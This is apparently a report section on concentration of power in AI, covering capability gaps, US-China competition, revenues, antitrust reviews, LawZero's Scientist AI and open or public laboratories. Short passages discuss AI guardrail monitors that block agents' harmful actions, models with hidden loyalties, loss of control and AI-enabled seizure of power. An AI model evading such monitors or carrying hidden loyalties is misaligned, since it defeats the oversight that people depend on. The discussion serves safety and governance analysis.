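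These votes probably make the models look closer in ability than they are. Two models can write equally good emails while only one can finish a day's programming. Stanford HAI also warns that a high Arena ranking may partly reflect how well a developer has adapted its models to the site.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses harder tests, gave similar results in the spring. In Epoch AI's data up to May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored between 156 and 157, and Meta's Muse Spark scored 155. The margins of error overlap, so the order of these four companies was uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, scored just under 152. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released much stronger models, so these scores don't show which company leads in December.

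Counting models also does not show how little outsiders can learn from them. Industry produced more than 90 percent of the notable models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026). Developers released 80 of that year's 95 notable models without their training code and made only four fully open source, according to Fudan University's summary of the report.

### How long the others take to catch up

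Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones. For January to May 2026, it estimated a gap of four months, or 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap is wider for some skills. Epoch AI's collection *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking in October 2026, and at about seven for following the assembly of IKEA furniture.

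If the length of tasks AI models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, as METR found for software tasks, a model four months behind the leader can handle tasks a little under half as long, and one seven months behind can handle tasks about a quarter as long.

The usual way of measuring the lag can also understate it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) takes each leading open model and finds when a closed model first reached the same score. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, matching the closed model GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. The 3.4-month figure measures how old GLM-5.2's level of ability was, and nobody could know in June how long an open model would need to reach 60. The method also measures the lag on each open model's release day, when the model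 is closest to the frontier, and leaves out unreleased closed models.

Still, a few months is a short time in most industries. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card performed as well as the best models had a year or less earlier. People can probably run last year's best AI at home. That would have seemed very hopeful to OpenAI's founders, who worried about a leader so far ahead that last year's AI would be useless against it.

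### The United States and China

American and Chinese models have drawn much closer in performance since 2023. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points on Arena, which rates models by users' votes, while the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000. With a gap of 300 points, voters would prefer the American model about 85 percent of the time. By March 2026 the best American model led by 2.7 percent, or about 40 points, which corresponds to winning 56 percent of votes.

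Chinese companies achieved this with much less compute. Epoch AI estimates that they owned just over 5 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, or about a million H100-equivalents, less than any of the four largest American owners. The estimate excludes chips they rent abroad and chips smuggled into China despite American export controls. Epoch AI puts the smuggled Nvidia chips at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, so Chinese companies could have more than twice as much compute as the first estimate, which would still be far less than Google has.

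The difference in investment is larger. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures leave out state funding, so the real difference is smaller. AI News reported that of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 50 came from American developers, 30 from Chinese developers, and 15 from the rest of the world.

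Chinese laboratories make it harder for an American company to gain a monopoly, and several of them give their models away. But advanced AI is still concentrated in two countries, and people elsewhere have little influence over either. Somebody in Kenya or Brazil can choose between American and Chinese models more freely than in 2023, but can't vote for the governments that regulate the companies behind them.

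### Users, revenue and valuations

OpenAI has around one billion users, according to Epoch AI. Shares of users are hard to compare because many people use several chatbots, and one business account may bring in more money than a million free users. Eadicicco and Duffy reported in *OpenAI files for IPO* that OpenAI expected 122 million subscribers in 2026, which would be about one user in eight.

The companies rank differently by revenue. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was almost three times Anthropic's $4.5 billion. But by May 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue was approaching $45 billion, not far below the level OpenAI reached in late November. Anthropic therefore probably earned more than OpenAI for at least part of the year, which suggests that even the company with the best-known product can lose its lead in revenue within months.

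The two companies also count their revenue differently. When a customer pays Amazon to use an Anthropic model, Anthropic books the whole payment as revenue and treats Amazon's cut as a cost. When customers paid Microsoft for OpenAI's models, OpenAI booked only its 20 percent share, and since April 2026 it has received nothing from those sales. OpenAI's revenue therefore understates how much people use its models. Google earns much of its return on AI through search advertising and cloud contracts, so nobody can calculate precise market shares.

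Anthropic's valuation passed OpenAI's in May, and by November investors valued both companies at more than $1 trillion.

These valuations reflect expected future profits and don't measure anyone's control of AI today. They suggest that investors weren't certain any particular company would win. If investors had been sure that OpenAI would be the only company to build AGI and would keep it to itself, they wouldn't have paid so much for Anthropic. But the prices would also make sense if investors expected one of the two to take nearly everything and thought each was equally likely to do so, so they are little evidence of whether a monopoly is coming.

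### Claude Mythos Preview and models kept from the public

A company can also have AI that nobody else may use, which revenue and public rankings don't reflect. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at hacking. Only selected organisations could use it, to secure their own software, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

Anthropic had a good reason for the restriction. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, although its practical advantage at finding them was less clear. If Anthropic had sold it to the public, criminals could have used it before defenders had repaired anything. But for those two months, a private company also decided by its own judgement which organisations got an important security advantage first, and those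 it left out had nowhere to appeal.

The period of exclusive access was short. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Open models have also become much better at hacking. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Working from a published fix is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the fix shows where the flaw was.

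### What competition authorities found

Most links between cloud companies and AI developers are partnerships, in which the cloud company buys a minority stake in the developer and the developer agrees to rent the cloud company's computers. Authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union have examined several of these partnerships.

In January 2025 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American competition authorities, published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received shares in the AI developers or part of their revenue, along with some rights to be consulted or to limit what the developers did. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder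 for other companies to get chips and engineers and for developers to switch clouds, and could give the cloud companies sensitive information that their rivals couldn't see. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

In late 2024, as part of its case against Google's search monopoly, the US Department of Justice asked the court to make Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. It dropped that demand in March 2025 and asked for advance notice of future AI investments instead. In September 2025 the judge barred Google from exclusive contracts for distributing several products, including its Gemini app.

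Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had to decide whether the partnerships counted as mergers. In 2024 it concluded that Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic did not qualify for an investigation. In March 2025 it reached the same conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI, finding that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but that this had never grown into control, so there was no new merger to review. When Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection and licensed its technology in 2024, the authority did treat the deal as a merger, but cleared it because it didn't expect competition to suffer much.

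The European Commission also decided in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI, so European merger rules didn't apply. It wanted to examine the Inflection deal, but several member states withdrew their requests for a review after the EU's highest court limited the Commission's power to take such cases.

None of these reviews undid a partnership. They were mainly about whether one company had gained control of another. But a developer can depend heavily on a supplier that doesn't legally control it, as OpenAI's board found in November 2023.

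American rules may require companies to report more of these deals in future. In March 2026 the FTC asked for public comments on exemptions from the duty to report deals in advance, including for "reverse acqui-hires", according to Mondaq's *The HSR Rollercoaster*. In such a deal, a large company takes a start-up's people and technology without buying the start-up, as happened with Inflection. A court had thrown out the FTC's previous reporting form, and the agency expected to propose a new one by the end of the year.

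The antitrust authorities have also become less independent of the White House. National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers* reported that the Supreme Court now allows presidents to dismiss FTC commissioners without giving a reason, and that the Justice Department's antitrust chief left in February amid reports of clashes with the White House over merger enforcement. Authorities that answer to the president are poorly placed to stop the president and an AI company from gathering power together.

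### Google in 2015 and Google now

Google once employed perhaps a quarter of the world's deep learning specialists. It now owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than anyone else, but it no longer dominates the field. OpenAI had a tiny fraction of Google's chips in 2017, but by the end of 2025 it was probably using slightly more compute than Google DeepMind.

If size alone makes an AI company dangerous, there are now more dangerous ones than the founders feared. The parent company of Google, the old leader, was worth a little over $500 billion at the end of 2015. Investors now value each of the new leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, at more than twice that, which is well above the 2015 figure even after adjusting for inflation.

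Joining the leaders has become much harder. In the summer of 2017, OpenAI had 600 graphics chips and could still hope to catch up. The smallest of the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates now uses the equivalent of 615,000 H100s. That is about a thousand times as many chips, and each H100 is far more powerful than a 2017 chip.

The leading AI companies are not fully independent of each other. Google competes with Anthropic but has also invested in it and rents it chips, so a customer who switches from Google's Gemini to Anthropic's Claude probably still sends Google some money.

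## Non-profit, public and international laboratories as alternatives

Several organisations without shareholders still work on advanced AI, though none trains frontier models. LawZero, in Montreal, wants to invent a safer kind of AI. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and a few similar groups publish everything about the models they build, so that outsiders can learn how such models work. Governments buy computers for researchers, and some writers want many governments to build advanced AI together, as European countries study particle physics at CERN.

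### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio said in 2014 that there was no need to worry about who would own the first true AI. He has since told CBS News, in *We're racing towards huge dangers*, that he should have seen the most serious risks earlier. In June 2025 he founded LawZero with about $30 million from donors. In *Introducing LawZero*, he wrote that the organization would put safety ahead of commercial imperatives.

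In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million (a little over US$200 million). According to LawZero (2026), the money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and a computing centre in Canada. OpenAI planned to spend US$50 billion on compute in 2026, which is about as much as the full C$300 million every day and a half.

LawZero chose to be a non-profit "to ensure it is insulated from market and government pressures", as BetaKit reported. Non-profit status protects it from shareholders but much less from governments, since two of them, Canada and Germany, may now supply about 85 percent of all the money it has raised. Ministers in both countries justified the grant partly by national interest. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, wants the next generation of AI built "on Canadian terms", and his German counterpart spoke of technological sovereignty. The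 governments may never interfere, and having two government backers is safer than having a single backer, but LawZero would find it hard to refuse a request from either.

### A predictor with no stake in the answer

Bengio thinks that current training methods give AI goals that nobody chose. A model first learns to imitate people, who want to survive and get their way, and then learns to give answers that people reward. His alternative, Scientist AI, would only estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Its training data would distinguish "someone wrote that the Earth is flat" from "the Earth is flat". To explain why somebody wrote the sentence, the system would have to estimate whether it is true or whether the writer was mistaken or lying. It would learn what a plain statement of fact looks like from things people can check, such as mathematical proofs and the output of computer programs.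 It could then answer questions of the same form about politics or psychology, where answers are much harder to check. Its training would never reward it for what happens after it answers, so it would have no incentive to slant an answer to influence events.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed three uses for such a system: speeding up science, helping people build even more capable AI safely, and acting as a guardrail. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that an ordinary AI agent's proposed action would cause harm, and a separate program would block the action if the chance was too high.

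Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, tried to put a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would make some serious harm too likely even with its guardrail in place. Under their assumptions,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when all the predictors that training could start from are grouped by how well they do on the training objective. *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000 (invented figures), the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

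Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because a serious harm would take many false reassurances that fit together, and few predictors would produce that pattern by accident. They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards consequences. Both expectations are plausible, but they have only argued for them and haven't measured either number. They have also listed what the program that sorts the training data into claims and facts must do, but haven't written it. The limit doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the predictor.

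### Too late and too small

According to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, 2026), critics say Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter because frontier models improve so fast and cost so much to match. In that interview, recorded in April, Bengio described what LawZero needed to do "in the coming year or two". If frontier models keep improving at the pace METR has measured, they will be far more capable by the end of that period.

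He agreed that LawZero was small. He told 80,000 Hours that even hundreds of millions of dollars would be "peanuts" compared with what the leading companies have, and that training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions. The Canadian and German grant would roughly pay for one training run of 10^26 operations, leaving nothing for salaries or the many failed experiments that a new method needs.

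LawZero therefore plans to prove the idea at low cost. It would train models with fewer than about ten billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It would also retrain existing open-weight models, which gives a more capable system but loses the mathematical guarantee. It is already hard to tell from this second test whether honesty makes a model less capable. Bengio said that most open models do worse on standard tests after almost any retraining, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests.

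Bengio hopes that companies will pay for larger versions if the tests go well, so LawZero's success may depend on the companies whose models it objects to. This dependence is not a serious weakness for preventing accidents, because a working guardrail would be useful whoever owned it. It might also be useful quite soon, since a company could add it to its existing agents without replacing them.

Linch, a reader of the interview, raised a different objection on an online forum. He imagined two armies, one with an AI that answers questions about where to aim and one with an AI that simply shoots. The second army would have the advantage, and businesses might face the same choice. Bengio answers that a program can turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would most probably achieve a goal safely. Nobody knows yet whether such an agent could compete with one trained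 directly to act. Another reader, Michael Dickens, expected many people to ask a Scientist AI how to build superintelligence without ever asking whether the plan was safe.

Scientist AI would do little to prevent a few people from controlling AI. Bengio said that a worldwide dictatorship built with AI is now probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent loss of control. Anyone planning to seize power with AI has to trust it first, and a reliable Scientist AI would make that easier. The guardrail could block requests to help with a coup, but whoever ran it could switch that rule off. Bengio therefore wants international agreements as well as better technology.

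### The appeal to leave

On 8 October 2026, Bengio asked researchers at the leading companies to quit if they put safety first. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he wrote that the companies' safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected each company's belief that it has to reach advanced AI first because only it can be trusted, and he rejected the same argument for countries. He also wrote that LawZero and similar groups lacked time and people.

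Bengio granted that employees had real reasons to stay, above all that they have "vastly more information and resources" than the public to change things for the better. Hashim (2026), in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, suggested that the economists and philosophers who had recently joined AI companies may have been drawn even more by access to what happens inside than by the money. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical professor. Hashim worried that the people best able to criticise the companies were all going to work for them.

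Leaving can also cost more than a salary, because many employees hold valuable shares in their company and a non-profit has none to offer.

Gaining or losing one researcher hardly matters to a company with thousands of employees but could matter a lot to LawZero. But if the most careful people leave a company, the least careful ones will make the decisions. Threatening to resign can also achieve more than resigning, as OpenAI's staff showed in 2023. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, wants some employees to object loudly from inside and others to quit and speak publicly, because companies are afraid of losing people they need. This seems more sensible than giving everyone the same advice. Someone who sees internal safety test results and can delay a release would be hard to replace, while someone whose safety work mostly makes the product easier to sell would probably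 do more good at LawZero.

### Four laboratories that publish everything

Companies such as Moonshot release a model's finished parameters but usually do not publish the training data. A few non-profit and public laboratories also publish the data, the code and copies of the model saved at different stages of training. With all of these, a researcher can trace where in training a model learned a false claim, or repeat part of the training with one thing changed.

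| Laboratory | Known funding | Chips used for a leading model | Best-known result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) | $152 million over five years for one open-model project | 1,024 H100s for about eight weeks | Olmo 3 (2025), 32 billion parameters | Active, after losing its leading model builders |
| EleutherAI | Donations and donated computing | 96 A100s for about 11 weeks | GPT-NeoX-20B (2022), 20 billion parameters | A small institute that mainly studies how models work |
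| BigScience | Public computer time worth about €3 million | 384 A100s for about three and a half months | BLOOM (2022), 176 billion parameters | Ended in 2022 |
| Apertus | 20 million Swiss francs for the wider programme | Up to 4,096 GH200s | Apertus (2025), 70 billion parameters | Programme has funding until 2028 |

The A100 is the Nvidia chip that came before the H100, and a GH200 combines an H100-class chip with an ordinary processor.

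EleutherAI began in 2020 as an online chat group of volunteers who wanted to make an open copy of GPT-3. They never matched its size, but GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest openly available model of its type when it came out. Their most lasting contribution is probably Pythia, a family of models made for studying how training works. In 2025 EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute found that removing texts about dangerous biology from the training data makes it much harder to retrain an open model to help with biological weapons, which they could only test by training models from scratch.

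The company Hugging Face coordinated BigScience, a one-year collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers. They used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, a language model, on text in 46 human languages. BLOOM came out two years after GPT-3 and was about as large, but it did slightly worse on average in tests that Stanford ran in English.

Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre built Apertus, a language model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. They left out websites whose owners had objected. Apertus came close to Meta's Llama 3.1, which was a year older, on tests of general knowledge, but was weaker at mathematics and programming. Switzerland now has a model that no foreign company can withdraw, although Swiss companies that want the best AI for writing software will still buy it from abroad.

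Ai2 had the most money of the four. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set it up in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded. Nvidia and the National Science Foundation, a US government agency, are providing $152 million for its open-model project, or about $30 million a year. OpenAI planned to spend more than 1,600 times that annual amount on compute in 2026. Training Ai2's Olmo 3 took about 1.4 million chip-hours, which OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could in principle have supplied in under an hour.

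In March 2026 Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and Hanna Hajishirzi, who led work on Olmo, left for Microsoft's superintelligence team. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* linked their departure to a change in funding. Ai2's main backer is now a $3.1 billion foundation, created on Allen's instructions, that prefers practical applications to expensive model-building. According to 陳's Chinese-language report *開源AI在美國涼了*, Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, said that a non-profit could hardly compete using charitable money when companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train a single frontier model.

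OpenAI's founders had reached the same conclusion in 2017 and gave up their original structure to raise more money. Ai2 stayed a charity and lost the people who built its best models. It still had about 200 staff when Farhadi's departure was announced, GeekWire reported, but its ambitions have become more modest. On 30 November Ai2 released Olmicro, five models for studying how abilities develop during training. The largest has 2.7 billion parameters, about a thousandth as many as Kimi K3. *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes a research assistant with four billion parameters, which Ai2 released the next day.

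Small, fully open models are useful for checking how AI works. According to Ai2, outside researchers have used its models to find unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge. But these laboratories get some of their money from the companies they are meant to be an alternative to. Nvidia supports both Ai2 and LawZero. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Google is giving Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn a Google weather model into an open tool for climate research. The companies can stop giving, though their gifts don't make the research worse.

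### Government projects and public computers

OpenAI's leaders once expected a government to take over. On 21 July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and wrote that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Emails published by OpenAI show that Brockman replied by sketching his three-stage path, which ended in a government project. He didn't say which government or who would be in charge.

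In 2024 a commission that advises the American Congress on China urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. No government has openly set up such a programme, but governments have bought computers for researchers. One of these, Britain's Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 GH200 chips. In 2023 an American task force proposed that the government spend $2.6 billion over six years on a shared research resource, which so far exists mainly as a pilot. The European Union wants to help build up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Private companies would pay much of the cost.

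These programmes are small by the industry's standards. The American proposal comes to about $430 million a year, less than 1 percent of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. The five European sites together would have fewer chips than the 1.74 million H100-equivalents OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, though newer chips would narrow the gap.

Governments usually divide time on public computers among hundreds of projects in medicine, climate science and AI, so no single team gets enough to train a very large model of the kind frontier laboratories build. The shared time helps universities, which could use it to test companies' claims. Buying the computers also sends more money to Nvidia, whose chip business is already the most concentrated part of the industry.

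### A CERN for AI

*A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) attributes the call for a CERN for AI to a single advocate, the psychologist Gary Marcus. He wanted a laboratory large enough for ambitious basic research, with scientists from many fields and results that the whole world could use. Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 because none of them could afford the best particle accelerators alone. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the same case for AI, because its fixed costs are now too high for universities and even some countries.

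People use the phrase for at least three different institutions. One would just share computers among large research projects, like a bigger version of the public programmes. Another would study only safety. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes such a project, with a lot of computing power, leading experts and access to companies' models. The companies would have to agree to that access, but the project wouldn't need to build the strongest AI itself.

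The most ambitious version of an international laboratory would build advanced AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a single, highly secure laboratory run jointly by its member countries, which would ban everyone else from developing advanced AI. The consortium would share the benefits.

CERN is an awkward model for a joint AI laboratory. Its founding treaty bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. A physics laboratory can do so safely, but publishing the design of a very powerful AI would give it to everyone, including governments outside the agreement. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* raises this difficulty for a joint frontier laboratory, which would have to develop technology powerful enough to affect the balance of power while keeping it from spreading. CERN's yearly budget is also too small,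 at roughly a thirtieth of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

### A monopoly with many owners

The objection to a joint laboratory depends on what happens to the companies. If they keep operating, the laboratory is one more competitor, probably slower and poorer than the others, and could intensify the race. If governments close the companies down or take them over, one organisation controls all advanced AI, which is what OpenAI's founders wanted to prevent.

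A national project has the same problem in a more severe form. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers what could happen if the US government took direct control of AGI development. Such a project might use so much of the available computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. The president would then control both the army and the only advanced AI, and no rival company would be left to refuse to help or to build tools for resisting the government.

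Defenders of a joint project argue that it doesn't have to race anyone, so it can spend as long as it likes on safety, as the lone team does in the game by Armstrong and colleagues. They add that voters and courts can hold a government to account in ways that don't apply to a company, and that governments already have much of the power that a joint project would give them. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, and Hashim reported that officials were approving its customers one by one. A formal project with written rules might be easier to control than such informal pressure.

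The best reply is that several countries could share control. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a single company or government is too likely to fall into the hands of people who abuse its power, whereas a varied group of countries can cope with one bad member. He would start with democracies that promise to develop AI safely, share its benefits and never use it to dominate others. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* similarly argues that such a group would be most legitimate if its members came from every region and answered to their own voters.

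An international laboratory can prevent concentration only if its members can stop one another. If votes followed contributions and one country paid 60 percent, that country would control the laboratory. Even with equal votes, the country hosting the chips could send in police to seize them. The members could reduce that risk by placing the data centres in several countries and requiring more than one member's approval to run any model. These safeguards would slow decisions in an emergency, and nobody has tried them on AI.

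Bengio's appeal mentions a discouraging precedent. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control, and within a year the plan had failed. One reason was that the Americans meant to keep their bombs until inspections were working, while the Soviet Union wanted them to give up the bombs first. A country that leads in AI would probably also insist on keeping its advantage until inspections were working, and its rivals would have the same reason to refuse.

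Smaller groups of countries could begin without the countries that lead in AI. LawZero already has money from two governments, and Bengio thinks countries such as Canada, Britain and Australia could overtake the leading laboratories by concentrating on safety. This looks very optimistic given their budgets. But they could share a safety laboratory without overtaking anyone, and a company would find it harder to refuse access to its models if several governments asked together.

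### Useful without matching the frontier

The alternatives may not need to keep up with the frontier, as Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen argue in *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, published by the Decentralization Research Center in October 2026. They interviewed 36 people who build or study alternatives and mapped nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards. They found that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but that working alternatives exist everywhere else and do not depend on matching the frontier.

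Much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer, including three case studies by the builders. A system can also work without being widely used. But the basic claim is right for many purposes. A hospital that summarises patients' notes, or a Swiss canton that answers letters in Romansh, doesn't need a model that can prove famous theorems. If either can do the job with a model it controls, a distant company has less power over it.

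OpenAI's founders had a different fear, that whoever had the best AI could overpower everyone who didn't. That power would come from chips and frontier training, the two exceptions that Vance-Law and Bligen found. A thousand hospitals with modest models of their own couldn't stop a company or government from using a far better one to break into their computers. According to an essay quoted in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, no number of smaller institutions can undo the concentration at the frontier, but they are still valuable because a company that has to satisfy many independent organisations can't get its way by winning over a single regulator.

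That kind of bargaining power is most useful while companies need customers and governments still set the rules. Smaller laboratories could also help directly by checking the strongest models. Finding a hidden loyalty in a model may depend more on skill and access than on having a better model. Researchers can practise on fully open models such as Ai2's, where they know exactly what went into the training. To use those skills on a frontier model, they would need the company to give them access, either voluntarily or because a law requires it.
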